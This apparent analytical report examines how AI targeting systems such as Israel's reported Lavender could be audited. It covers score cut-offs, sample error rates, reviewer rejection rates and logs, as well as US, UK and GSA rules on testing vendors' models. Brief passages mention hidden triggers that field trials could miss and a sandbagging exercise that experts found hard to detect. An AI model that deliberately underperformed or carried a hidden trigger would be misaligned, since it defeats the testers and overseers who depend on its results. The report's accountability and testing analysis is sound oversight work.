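Officers described constant pressure for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. This pressure suggests why someone might have lowered Lavender's cut-off, but the totals include buildings that Lavender had no part in choosing, so they do not show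 how far the cut-off fell.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a legal scholar and a computer scientist who studied the published evidence, explains how the scoring probably works. The system learns from a small number of confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data, including phone locations, movements, payments and family ties, resemble theirs. Computer scientists call this positive-unlabelled learning because only the confirmed militants are labelled, and nobody has confirmed that the others are civilians.

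A score produced this way is not automatically a probability of membership. If the confirmed members are a random selection of all members, then

P(confirmed | data) = c × P(member | data)

where c is the share of members whom analysts have already confirmed. If c is 10 per cent, a person with a 50 per cent chance of being a member has only a 5 per cent chance of being in the confirmed file, so the developer has to estimate c before the score can mean anything definite. The formula also fails if the confirmed members are unusual. A system that learned mainly from commanders might give high scores to people who make many short phone calls, which could include ambulance dispatchers.

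The army approved wide use of Lavender after a sample check. According to Abraham, intelligence staff manually examined several hundred of the people Lavender had selected. Ynetnews reports that they concluded Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time. After that, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly making sure it was a man, and checked dozens a day. He told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

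### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report on the day it appeared, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). It has since acknowledged that Lavender exists. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* quotes the IDF's description of a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says an analyst may not treat a person as a target only because the database includes him. Its own published description of its data tools (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) presents them as support for intelligence analysts.

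An Israeli military source told JNS, in *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, that a strike goes through five stages. Analysts compile the intelligence, and another intelligence officer verifies it. Planners who took no part in that work then prepare the strike, lawyers review it, and an operational commander decides. The commander may reconsider if new information arrives before the attack.

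The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A database can contain a score, and an officer can formally approve every name after looking at it for 20 seconds. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)*, a paper on military decision software, notes that Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, but a spreadsheet can also rank people and apply a cut-off.

The disagreement is over whether Lavender predicts membership and whether analysts confirmed its suggestions from other sources. An auditor could settle the first question by looking for a trained model and a column of scores. For the second, she could draw a random sample of strikes and check whether analysts had gathered intelligence independently of Lavender before each strike was approved.

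### Evidence since 2024

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli military witnesses. One of them, who seems to have helped develop Lavender, put its margin of error at 15 per cent. He said it had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members and had "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of people who were not members. If the margin of error means the share of those numbers that were wrong, at least 9,000 were wrong, which fits his claim.

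His figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones. Some people have two phones, and others share one, so 60,000 numbers could represent far fewer people. The list might also have grown because the army lowered the cut-off, added data or counted at a later date.

The Times of Israel criticises the film for giving no dates or second sources for important claims and for rarely explaining how close a witness was to the events. The film also comes from the journalist who published the original report, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The IDF first objected that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or roles. After seeing the film, it published a ten-page reply, arguing that most of the witnesses knew only the early intelligence work and not the later planning and approval, according to Fabian's summary in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. The Guardian, which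 produced the film, answered that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a critical opinion piece.

The IDF's objection has more force against claims about final strike decisions than against claims about Lavender's scores, since intelligence staff would know the scores. There is also some evidence from The Jerusalem Post, which described a debate among senior IDF officers about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether staff had scrutinised its recommendations enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But none of these accounts includes the scores or error counts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis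 from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

### The limit on civilian deaths is a different threshold

Lavender's cut-off determines who counts as a suspect. The number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike affects whether the army attacks a suspect at home with his family. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior member in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted (2026)* cites a separate investigation, based on military records and more than 100 interviews, which traced the change in limits to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked up to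 20 civilians.

The IDF accepts that it used numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. It says its directives never automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior member or 200 for a senior one (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

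Under either account, an auditor would want the dated orders that set the numbers and a record of every proposed strike, including those that commanders rejected. If officers approved nearly every proposal with an estimate of up to 20 civilian deaths and hardly any above that, the number worked as a permission in practice. If they rejected many proposals below 20, the IDF's description would be more plausible.

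The audit also has to examine the two thresholds separately, because a change in either can raise the death toll. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Washington Post that the IDF seemed to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties while AI sped up the work, the NZ Herald reports. A more accurate Lavender would not by itself have reduced the number of relatives killed alongside people it correctly identified.

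A system's accuracy in identifying people also doesn't measure its accuracy in locating them. A soldier in *NAZA* described the bombing of an apartment after the father had gone out and left his phone behind, and said the man's two young daughters died. Suppose a system identifies members correctly 90 per cent of the time and correctly places them at home 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a real member would be at home in only 72 per cent of strikes.

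### One set of weights, two cut-offs

An invented example shows the effect of moving a cut-off. A system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are members of an armed group. A strict cut-off correctly flags 60 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of non-members. A looser one correctly flags 80 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 2 per cent of non-members.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
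|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Other people flagged | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Total flagged | 16,900 | 35,600 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 71% | 45% |
| Members missed | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| People classified correctly, out of everyone scored | 98.7% | 97.6% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so neither their hash nor anyone's score would reveal the change.

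The looser list is mostly wrong because non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1. Even a small error rate among 980,000 people produces more names than a high detection rate among 20,000. In general, if π is the share of members in the population, s the share of them that the system catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged people who are members = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

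If 2 per cent of the population are members and the system catches 60 per cent of them, then for 90 per cent of the list to be correct, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.14 per cent of non-members.

An officer deciding whether to loosen the cut-off should look at the people the change would add. The list grows by 18,700 people, of whom only 4,000, or 21 per cent, are members. The figure for the whole list is 45 per cent, so looking at that alone would make the additions seem more accurate than they are.

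The last row of the table shows how a truthful accuracy figure can mislead. A vendor could advertise almost 98 per cent accuracy for the looser setting because the system correctly leaves most people unflagged, but a program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent.

The same cut-off can also produce a much less accurate list in one place than in another. In a district of 100,000 people with 5,000 members, the strict setting flags 3,000 members and 475 others, so 86 per cent of the people on the list are members. In a district of the same size with 500 members, it flags 300 members and about 498 others, so only 38 per cent are members. This assumes that the system's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both districts. In a war they may not be, since people who flee their homes change their movements, borrow phones and move in with relatives.

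### What 300 checked names can prove

Suppose staff check 300 flagged people at random and confirm that 270 of them, or 90 per cent, are members. The usual 95 per cent margin for a sample is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points. The true figure for the list is therefore probably between 87 and 93 per cent. If that range applied to a list of 37,000, between roughly 2,500 and 5,000 of the people on it would not be members.

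The margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample, and only for the list that staff sampled. In the invented example, staff who checked a sample of 300 names at the strict cut-off would probably find between 66 and 76 per cent of them correct. Someone could then loosen the cut-off and keep quoting that result, even though the true figure had fallen to 45 per cent. If the Israeli army lowered its threshold after the check, as Abraham's source suggests it did on some days, the 90 per cent figure does not describe the names added as a result.

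Auditors also cannot use a sample of flagged people to estimate how many members the system missed, because none of those members is on the list. A sample of 300 is also too small to estimate accuracy precisely in a particular district. If 30 of the 300 came from one district and 27 of those were correctly flagged, the plausible range for accuracy in that district would be about 74 to 97 per cent.

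An audit also has to examine what counted as a correct identification. Fortune reports that the material used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the people checking a sample used the same broad definition, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. Suppose 30 of the 270 confirmed names were civil defence workers. Counting them as errors would lower the result from 90 to 80 per cent for the same sample and system. Checking a larger sample by the same broad definition would not fix the mistake.

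### Records an auditor would need

To do these calculations, an auditor would need to know how many people received each score, by date and district. A summary accuracy figure would not be enough for any of them. The score counts show how much a small change in the cut-off would change the list. In the example, if the strict cut-off is 80 and the looser one is 70, lowering the cut-off by one point adds 1,870 names on average, but most of the added names might have scores between 70 and 72.

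She would also need a set of people whose true status has been established, and the rules used to establish it. The best evidence would come from investigators who had not seen the scores, because an analyst who knows that a man scored 92 may read ambiguous phone calls as suspicious. The set should include people with low scores, so that she can estimate how many members the system misses and check whether people who score about 80 are members more often than those who score about 70.

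Every change to the cut-off should produce an entry in a log that the person making the change cannot edit. For the invented system, the log might contain these entries:

| Time of change | New cut-off | Ordered by | Stated reason | People above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 08:00 | 80 | Head of targeting | Setting approved after tests | 16,900 |
| 9 March, 21:40 | 70 | Duty officer | Too few targets for the next day | 35,600 |
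| 12 March, 07:15 | 80 | Head of targeting | Sample check found too many errors | 16,900 |

An investigator looking into a strike on 10 March would immediately ask whether the target's score was below 80. She could also make a less obvious check, which is whether staff had already copied names onto a separate strike list before the cut-off was raised on 12 March. Raising it would not remove those names, so some of the 18,700 extra ones might still be on the list in April. Whether the duty officer's order required a new legal review depends on the rules for reviewing weapons.

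An auditor needs error rates broken down by place, date and the cut-off in force at the time. Otherwise, a low error rate for a month spent mostly at a cut-off of 80 can hide a much higher rate on three days when the cut-off was 70. The auditor cannot get all of these error rates from strikes, because it may be impossible to establish who someone was after an attack has destroyed his home and phone. The IDF says it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. Those reviews would help an auditor, but if investigators choose incidents because something seemed to go wrong, the auditor cannot use them to calculate an error rate for all strikes.

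### How often reviewers say no

An auditor who knows how many names on the list are wrong can use the number that reviewers reject as evidence of how well the review works. In the strict setting, 4,900 of the 16,900 flagged people are not members. If reviewers reject 2 per cent of the list, they remove 338 names, and at least 4,562 non-members get through. When the cut-off falls and more than half of the list is wrong, a careful reviewer should reject many more. A rejection rate that stays at 2 per cent would suggest that reviewers are approving names without checking them.

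A high rejection rate can mislead too, since reviewers might reject real members at random. The auditor could test how often reviewers approve civilians and how often they reject members by running an exercise on a copy of the system. She would mix 100 files of men known to be civilians and 100 of men known to be members into the reviewers' queue, then count how many of each they approve. Reviewers who only check whether the target is male would approve all 200.

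Time records would help explain the result. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a team of ten could finish in under three days. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours. An army that wants thousands of new targets quickly therefore needs either many analysts or short reviews, and an auditor can easily check the number of analysts.

Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature is little evidence of who is being killed or on what scale. The five-stage procedure the military source described partly addresses this, because planners, lawyers or the commander could catch a mistake that a hurried intelligence officer missed. But a lawyer who receives a file in which the man is already listed as a Hamas member may examine only the expected harm to his neighbours. The auditor should ask for rejection rates and reasons at every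 stage, and count separately the rejections based on doubts about identity.

### Why a right against the vendor is not enough

A company that sells a scoring model can supply a default cut-off, but an armed force has good reasons to change it. The right setting depends on how much harm missing a member would do, how many analysts are available to check the names and how common members are in the area. A commander may know these things when the vendor does not, and many governments would not want a company to decide how much risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable. The same reasons apply to the scores at which Maven labels an object in a video.

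A vendor could comply with every request in an audit without revealing the most important decision, which is the cut-off used in operations. It could hand over the weights, the training data and honest test results at a cut-off of 80, but if the duty officer changed the cut-off on a classified network, the vendor might never learn of it. The contract can require the vendor to build a settings page where anyone changing the cut-off must enter their name and a reason, which are saved to a permanent log. Only an order or a law can make the armed force keep that log and give it to somebody outside the targeting unit, such as an inspector general.

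A system like Lavender, which the military reportedly built for itself, may have no contract that could include even the logging requirement. Outside access would depend entirely on the government, a court or the legislature.

### Language models without a visible cut-off

An auditor may find no threshold to inspect if a language model selects people. An analyst could give the model intelligence files and ask for "people with probable links" to an armed group, and it would return names without comparing a score with a number in a settings file. Changing "probable" to "possible" may have the same effect as lowering Lavender's cut-off, so the log has to record the exact wording of the request and the system prompt.

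A request for "the 50 most likely members" hides the threshold in a different way. The model will tend to list 50 names whether the files contain evidence against 200 people or only three. A daily quota also hides the threshold in a system with explicit scores, because the lowest score that puts someone on the list changes from day to day.

The auditor can ask the model to write a confidence score beside each name, but the model generates "85 per cent" as text, like the rest of its answer, and the estimate may be good or bad. She would have to test it as she would test Lavender's scores, by checking how many of the people marked 85 per cent are members.

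The auditor can also estimate the model's cut-off. She would prepare 1,000 old files with settled answers, arrange them from weak evidence to strong, and submit each one 20 times, because the answers may vary. If the model names a person in 2 of 20 runs when the file contains one suspicious phone call and in 18 of 20 when it contains three, its effective cut-off for that kind of evidence lies between one call and three. The results would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for that model, prompt and way of presenting the files. If the prompt changed, she would have to run the files again to see whether the cut-off had changed too.

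## Weapons reviews: American and British rules on testing before use

A state that adopts a new weapon usually has to check first that its forces can use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Such a review could in principle cover much of what an audit would. But the reviewer depends on facts that the vendor may hold, and someone may change the model soon after it is approved.

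More than 170 states, including the United Kingdom, are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the military services to conduct a legal review before they acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A later defence secretary could withdraw that policy without approval from Congress or any foreign government.

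### What a reviewer has to know

Lawyers ask three main questions about a weapon: whether it causes needless suffering, whether a commander can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether any treaty bans it. AI mostly affects the second question. No treaty sets a maximum error rate, and a weapon is not unlawful just because it sometimes misses. The lawyer therefore has to know where and against what the military will use the weapon, and how often it fails under those conditions.

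Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that finds and attacks rocket launchers. The reviewer would ask how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher in the region where the army plans to fly it, how large an area it searches and what it does when it loses its radio link. Testers can measure these things on the finished drone. The army sets the targeting threshold and decides whether to fly near towns. But the vendor may be the only one who knows whether the training pictures included the lorries that local farmers drive, which failures its engineers saw during development, and how the next version will differ. A tester who does not know that farm lorries were missing from the training data may not think to test the drone on them.

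The Pentagon has said little about how it checks such things. Its AI office would not say whether it had vetted four AI companies' models before awarding them contracts in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said the department would assess risks during prototyping. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the government could do "a lot more" with the weights than with access to the model alone. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance.

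### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon system.

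Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Their technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". That is the closest the directive comes to an audit right, but the directive, like the department's testing manual, binds only officials.

Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before approving fielding, the officials must confirm that a legal review is complete and that monitoring will detect changes in the weapon's data inputs, use and surroundings.

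Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive systems that attack incoming objects under an operator's supervision and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

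A weapon's category can depend on how the military chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly carry out an entire attack by themselves, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each target. If a commander dropped that rule, the drone could become an autonomous weapon without any change to its weights. The directive forbids commanders to change how a weapon is used in this way without the necessary approval.

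It is not clear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no programme had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons.

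In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. News outlets had not reported a new version by November, so the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version.

The memorandum also orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that knows about an update can test it, but the memorandum does not specify which changes are material or how much testing should follow.

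### Software that recommends targets

Maven displays and ranks possible targets, but an officer selects them and a separate weapon hits them. Directive 3000.09 could be read as excluding such software because it is an information system, or as covering it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The second reading rests on the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which includes those that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators". It also has some support in practice, since a Maven user can choose a target, match it to a weapon and order the strike in the same program.

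Even on the broad reading, the directive would require only testing and a legal review, because the senior review does not apply while an operator selects the targets. On the narrow reading, it would require none of the three. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action falls within the Pentagon's definitions. The department's separate manual on testing AI-enabled systems partly fills this gap for image recognition, but the version issued in 2024 excludes the language models that now answer questions in Maven.

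There is a reasonable case for the narrow reading. Maps, spreadsheets and databases also help officers choose targets, and reviewing each of them as a weapon would be impractical. The law already requires commanders to take precautions before every attack, whatever software they used. But those precautions depend on an officer catching the software's mistakes. If officers approve a name after 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender, the software largely determines whom the army attacks, errors included. Article 36 also covers any "means or method of warfare", which is broader than "weapon", so a state bound by it could have to review targeting software that the American directive leaves out, though states have not settled the point.

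The gap may soon matter more. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and the passage describes future systems. If Maven sent targets directly to a weapon and the operator could only cancel the attack, the combination would meet the directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would then need senior approval unless an exemption applied, even though the software might be almost identical to the version that needed none.

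### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the first part of the joint service publication JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI, whether or not the system is a weapon. It therefore covers a program that recommends targets as well as a drone that attacks them. The ministry did not publish a list of acceptable systems because it considers that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. Its policy requires "meaningful human control", and the form of human involvement depends on the context.

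JSP 936 covers an AI system's planning, data collection, model development, testing, use and later modification. To help teams document this, the ministry has prepared a template for a model card, a short record of a model's purpose and performance. It has also prepared sets of assurance questions and a framework for assessing ethical risks. The Defence AI Centre later published a handbook on putting the policy into practice. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook's message to developers and suppliers is that risks and obligations change over time and need continuous management.

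In Britain's JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" a recommended one. But in its cover note the ministry calls the publication in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement is to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is sensible for a new policy, but a programme could field a system for years without finishing its plan.

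JSP 936 has a chapter on suppliers, and according to its cover note, the ministry needs assurance that vendors' technologies are safe and reliable. But AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the document as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. A British official who needs a vendor's training records therefore needs a contract that grants the right to see them, much as an American official does.

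Outsiders would find it hard to check how thoroughly the ministry applies the policy. In July 2025 the toolkit in the policy's second part was not available to the general public, according to a resource page on *JSP 936* made with the ministry's research laboratory.

The Pentagon gives software teams that generate code with AI a clearer duty to record the model version than Directive 3000.09 gives officers who ask a model for targets, even though generating code is less dangerous. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 these teams have had to record the models and versions they use to generate code. The AI services they use must also let designated officials audit and monitor that use.

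### New weights, a new prompt and a lower threshold

Directive 3000.09 requires retesting more readily than reapproval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened its critical safety features. An autonomous weapon that already has senior approval needs it again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside what the officials approved.

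The table shows how these rules apply to three changes. All three fall within the scope of JSP 936, and the last column lists the documents each change would probably affect.

| Change | Retesting under Directive 3000.09 | New senior approval for an autonomous weapon | Likely effect under JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same task | Yes | Only if the new model differs substantially | New model card and test evidence |
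| New system prompt | Yes, if the prompt counts as part of the system | Likely if it adds a new class of target; otherwise doubtful | New configuration record; perhaps a new risk assessment |
| Lower decision threshold | Probably | Doubtful, unless the approval specified a threshold | New error rates and risk assessment |

New weights are the clearest case for retesting, although a vendor could argue that a retrained network with the same architecture uses the same algorithm and so needs no new approval. Even a routine-looking edit to a system prompt can change the target set, which is one of the directive's grounds for a new approval. For example, the old prompt might specify rocket launchers and the new one "launchers and supply vehicles".

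A change to the targeting threshold is the hardest to classify under these rules. Lowering the threshold changes no algorithm and adds no class of target, but it can turn a mostly correct target list into a mostly wrong one. One basis for a retest is the directive's rule on "operating states", which lets the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation order tests of each new or revised state. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A threshold could fit that definition, though the directive does not mention thresholds.

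In the invented example in the section on Lavender, a duty officer lowered a cut-off from 80 to 70 because there were too few targets for the next day. Under the American rules his order would not need senior approval, because people still selected the targets. If the system counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, the order would probably require a retest, and it would require a legal review if lowering the cut-off counted as a modification. If the system did not count as a weapon, the directive would require nothing. Under Article 36 a lawyer would have to decide whether the change made the system "new", but the article doesn't define the word. JSP 936 would cover the system in any case, but a British officer in a hurry might not think of a changed setting as a change to an AI project.

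Reviewers could prevent much of this argument by writing limits into the original approval. They might approve the system only with a given prompt and a threshold of 80 or more, for use against armoured vehicles in open country. Anyone wanting to go outside those limits would have to come back to the reviewers.

By contrast, a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 says the services may review a weapon's safety only once for a given "system, configuration and use case", unless a significant change makes it riskier, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A new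 prompt or threshold arguably creates a new configuration, which would allow another review. But finding out whether a change creates a new risk often requires testing it, so officials who assume that an update is harmless may miss a new risk.

Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days from the time the lawyers receive the necessary information, so they don't lose time if a vendor is slow to answer. The definition of "necessary" is important because lawyers can wait for the training data only if they count it as necessary.

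### Who is left to do the testing

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for many of these duties. It decides what data to collect after a weapon's initial tests and which changes need more testing. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. It has 268 weapons systems to oversee, almost six for each member of staff.

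Hegseth justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces. The services' own test agencies do most of the hands-on work, so halving the office that oversees them does not halve the number of tests. Slow testing also carries risks, and the counter-drone memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

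Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled faster adoption without the rigorous processes that had existed since the 1980s. Her objection is especially strong for AI. A missile may need one major round of tests before fielding and a few more over its life, but if a vendor replaces a model several times a year, an official must decide each time how much to retest. A smaller office will probably approve more of these updates based on the vendor's summary.

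Some of the testing may move elsewhere. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of autonomous warfare called Project Agincourt. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one new body to handle development tests and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Testers in the task force would learn quickly what users need, but they would work for the organisation responsible for getting the systems into use. Congress created the operational test office in 1983 partly to separate testing from that job.

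The British Ministry of Defence has spread the responsibility more widely by appointing a senior officer for responsible AI in each of its major organisations to oversee compliance, the UK Defence Journal reports. The appointments give outsiders someone to hold responsible, but do not show how many engineers each officer can call on to test a new model.

### Testing the whole system or inspecting the weights

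A government with few testers might reasonably spend their time on field trials rather than on inspecting weights. The legal questions are about what a weapon does, and nobody can tell from a weights file whether a drone will attack a farm lorry. A trial of the complete system includes the camera, the filters, the data connections and the tired operator. Any inspection of Maven's models could have missed the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike. Even with full access to the weights, experts do badly at some tasks, as the British sandbagging game showed. A vendor that refuses to hand over its weights may also agree to a trial.

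A trial covers few conditions. Suppose the army tests its drone in three kinds of terrain, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, each with and without jamming. Testing five attacks in each of the 54 combinations would take 270 flights. If all 270 succeeded, the army could be 95 per cent confident that the drone fails less than about 1.1 per cent of the time across that mixture. For any single combination, such as fog at dusk with jamming, five successful flights would rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent at the same confidence level. Testers would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 attacks, or a hidden trigger that they did not happen to include.

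Trial results also go out of date. If the flights take six weeks and the vendor delivers a new model every eight weeks, the results apply to the newest version for only two weeks in each cycle. If the army kept the older model to avoid this, it might miss fixes for faults that the trial had exposed.

With a copy of the model, the army could test each new version with fewer flights, even if nobody studies the weights. It could record what the drone's sensors saw on all 270 flights and play the recordings to each new version on a computer, which might take an afternoon. It would then fly again only in the conditions where the new version behaved differently, plus a few others as a check. Directive 3000.09 already directs testers to use simulation and automated tools whenever feasible. Recordings cannot replace all the flights, because they follow the path the drone flew under the old version.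 If the new version would have turned towards a different vehicle, the army has to fly the drone to find out what happens next.

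## Contract clauses and bills of 2025 and 2026

The directives on weapons reviews bind officials, not vendors. In 2025 and 2026, American officials and legislators drafted several contract clauses and bills that would impose duties on vendors. Most would require a company to hand over information about its model. A clause for purchases through a civilian agency gives the government the clearest right to run its own tests.

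### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other federal agencies, and Pentagon offices can also order from its contracts. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government test a system at any time with its own automated benchmarks.

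These tests would have covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", including its prompts and filters. The vendor would have had to supply the testing tools, and the government could have kept its test questions secret. But the tests were black-box, and the draft gave nobody access to the weights. On request, a vendor would have had to provide only documents it already had for commercial purposes.

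The draft also required the vendor, before withdrawing a model, to make reasonable efforts to offer its successor alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, so testers could compare the two. If the vendor identified a change that made answers more biased or weakened the safeguards, it had seven days to tell the government, which might already be using the changed model. The parties to an individual order could change these terms, but not the testing right.

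Companies criticised the draft's breadth, including its ban on foreign AI components, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA published a revised draft in June. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September.

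The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. It applies to new solicitations, and officials may add it to existing contracts. Some commenters on the drafts welcomed the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

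The final clause is narrower than the first draft. It covers a purchase only if a large language model is a "material feature" and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. In the rocket-launcher example, the clause would cover the language model that answers the analyst but not a separately purchased image detector or its threshold. It also doesn't cover agreements that the Pentagon negotiates directly with developers, such as those of May 2026 for classified networks.

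Within that scope, the government may still run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", according to the clause quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It may suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

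The final clause would be less useful to an investigator than the first draft. The draft counted logs and metadata as government data, which the government owned, but according to Mondaq, the final clause excludes them from its definition of data outputs. The system must still provide an audit trail with a summary of the steps it records, such as retrieving a document. If the system doesn't record which intelligence file it read, the summary won't identify the file.

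The clause applies to the company that signs the contract and to subcontractors that handle government data. During the summer consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", FedScoop reports. That principle is sensible for protecting data but works less well for an audit, because the developer usually knows most about the model's faults. Anthropic swore that it cannot see what the military asks Claude, so a developer in its position might not count as a subcontractor under the clause. The integrator would be responsible for the model but might depend on the developer to report changes and security incidents, as The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out.

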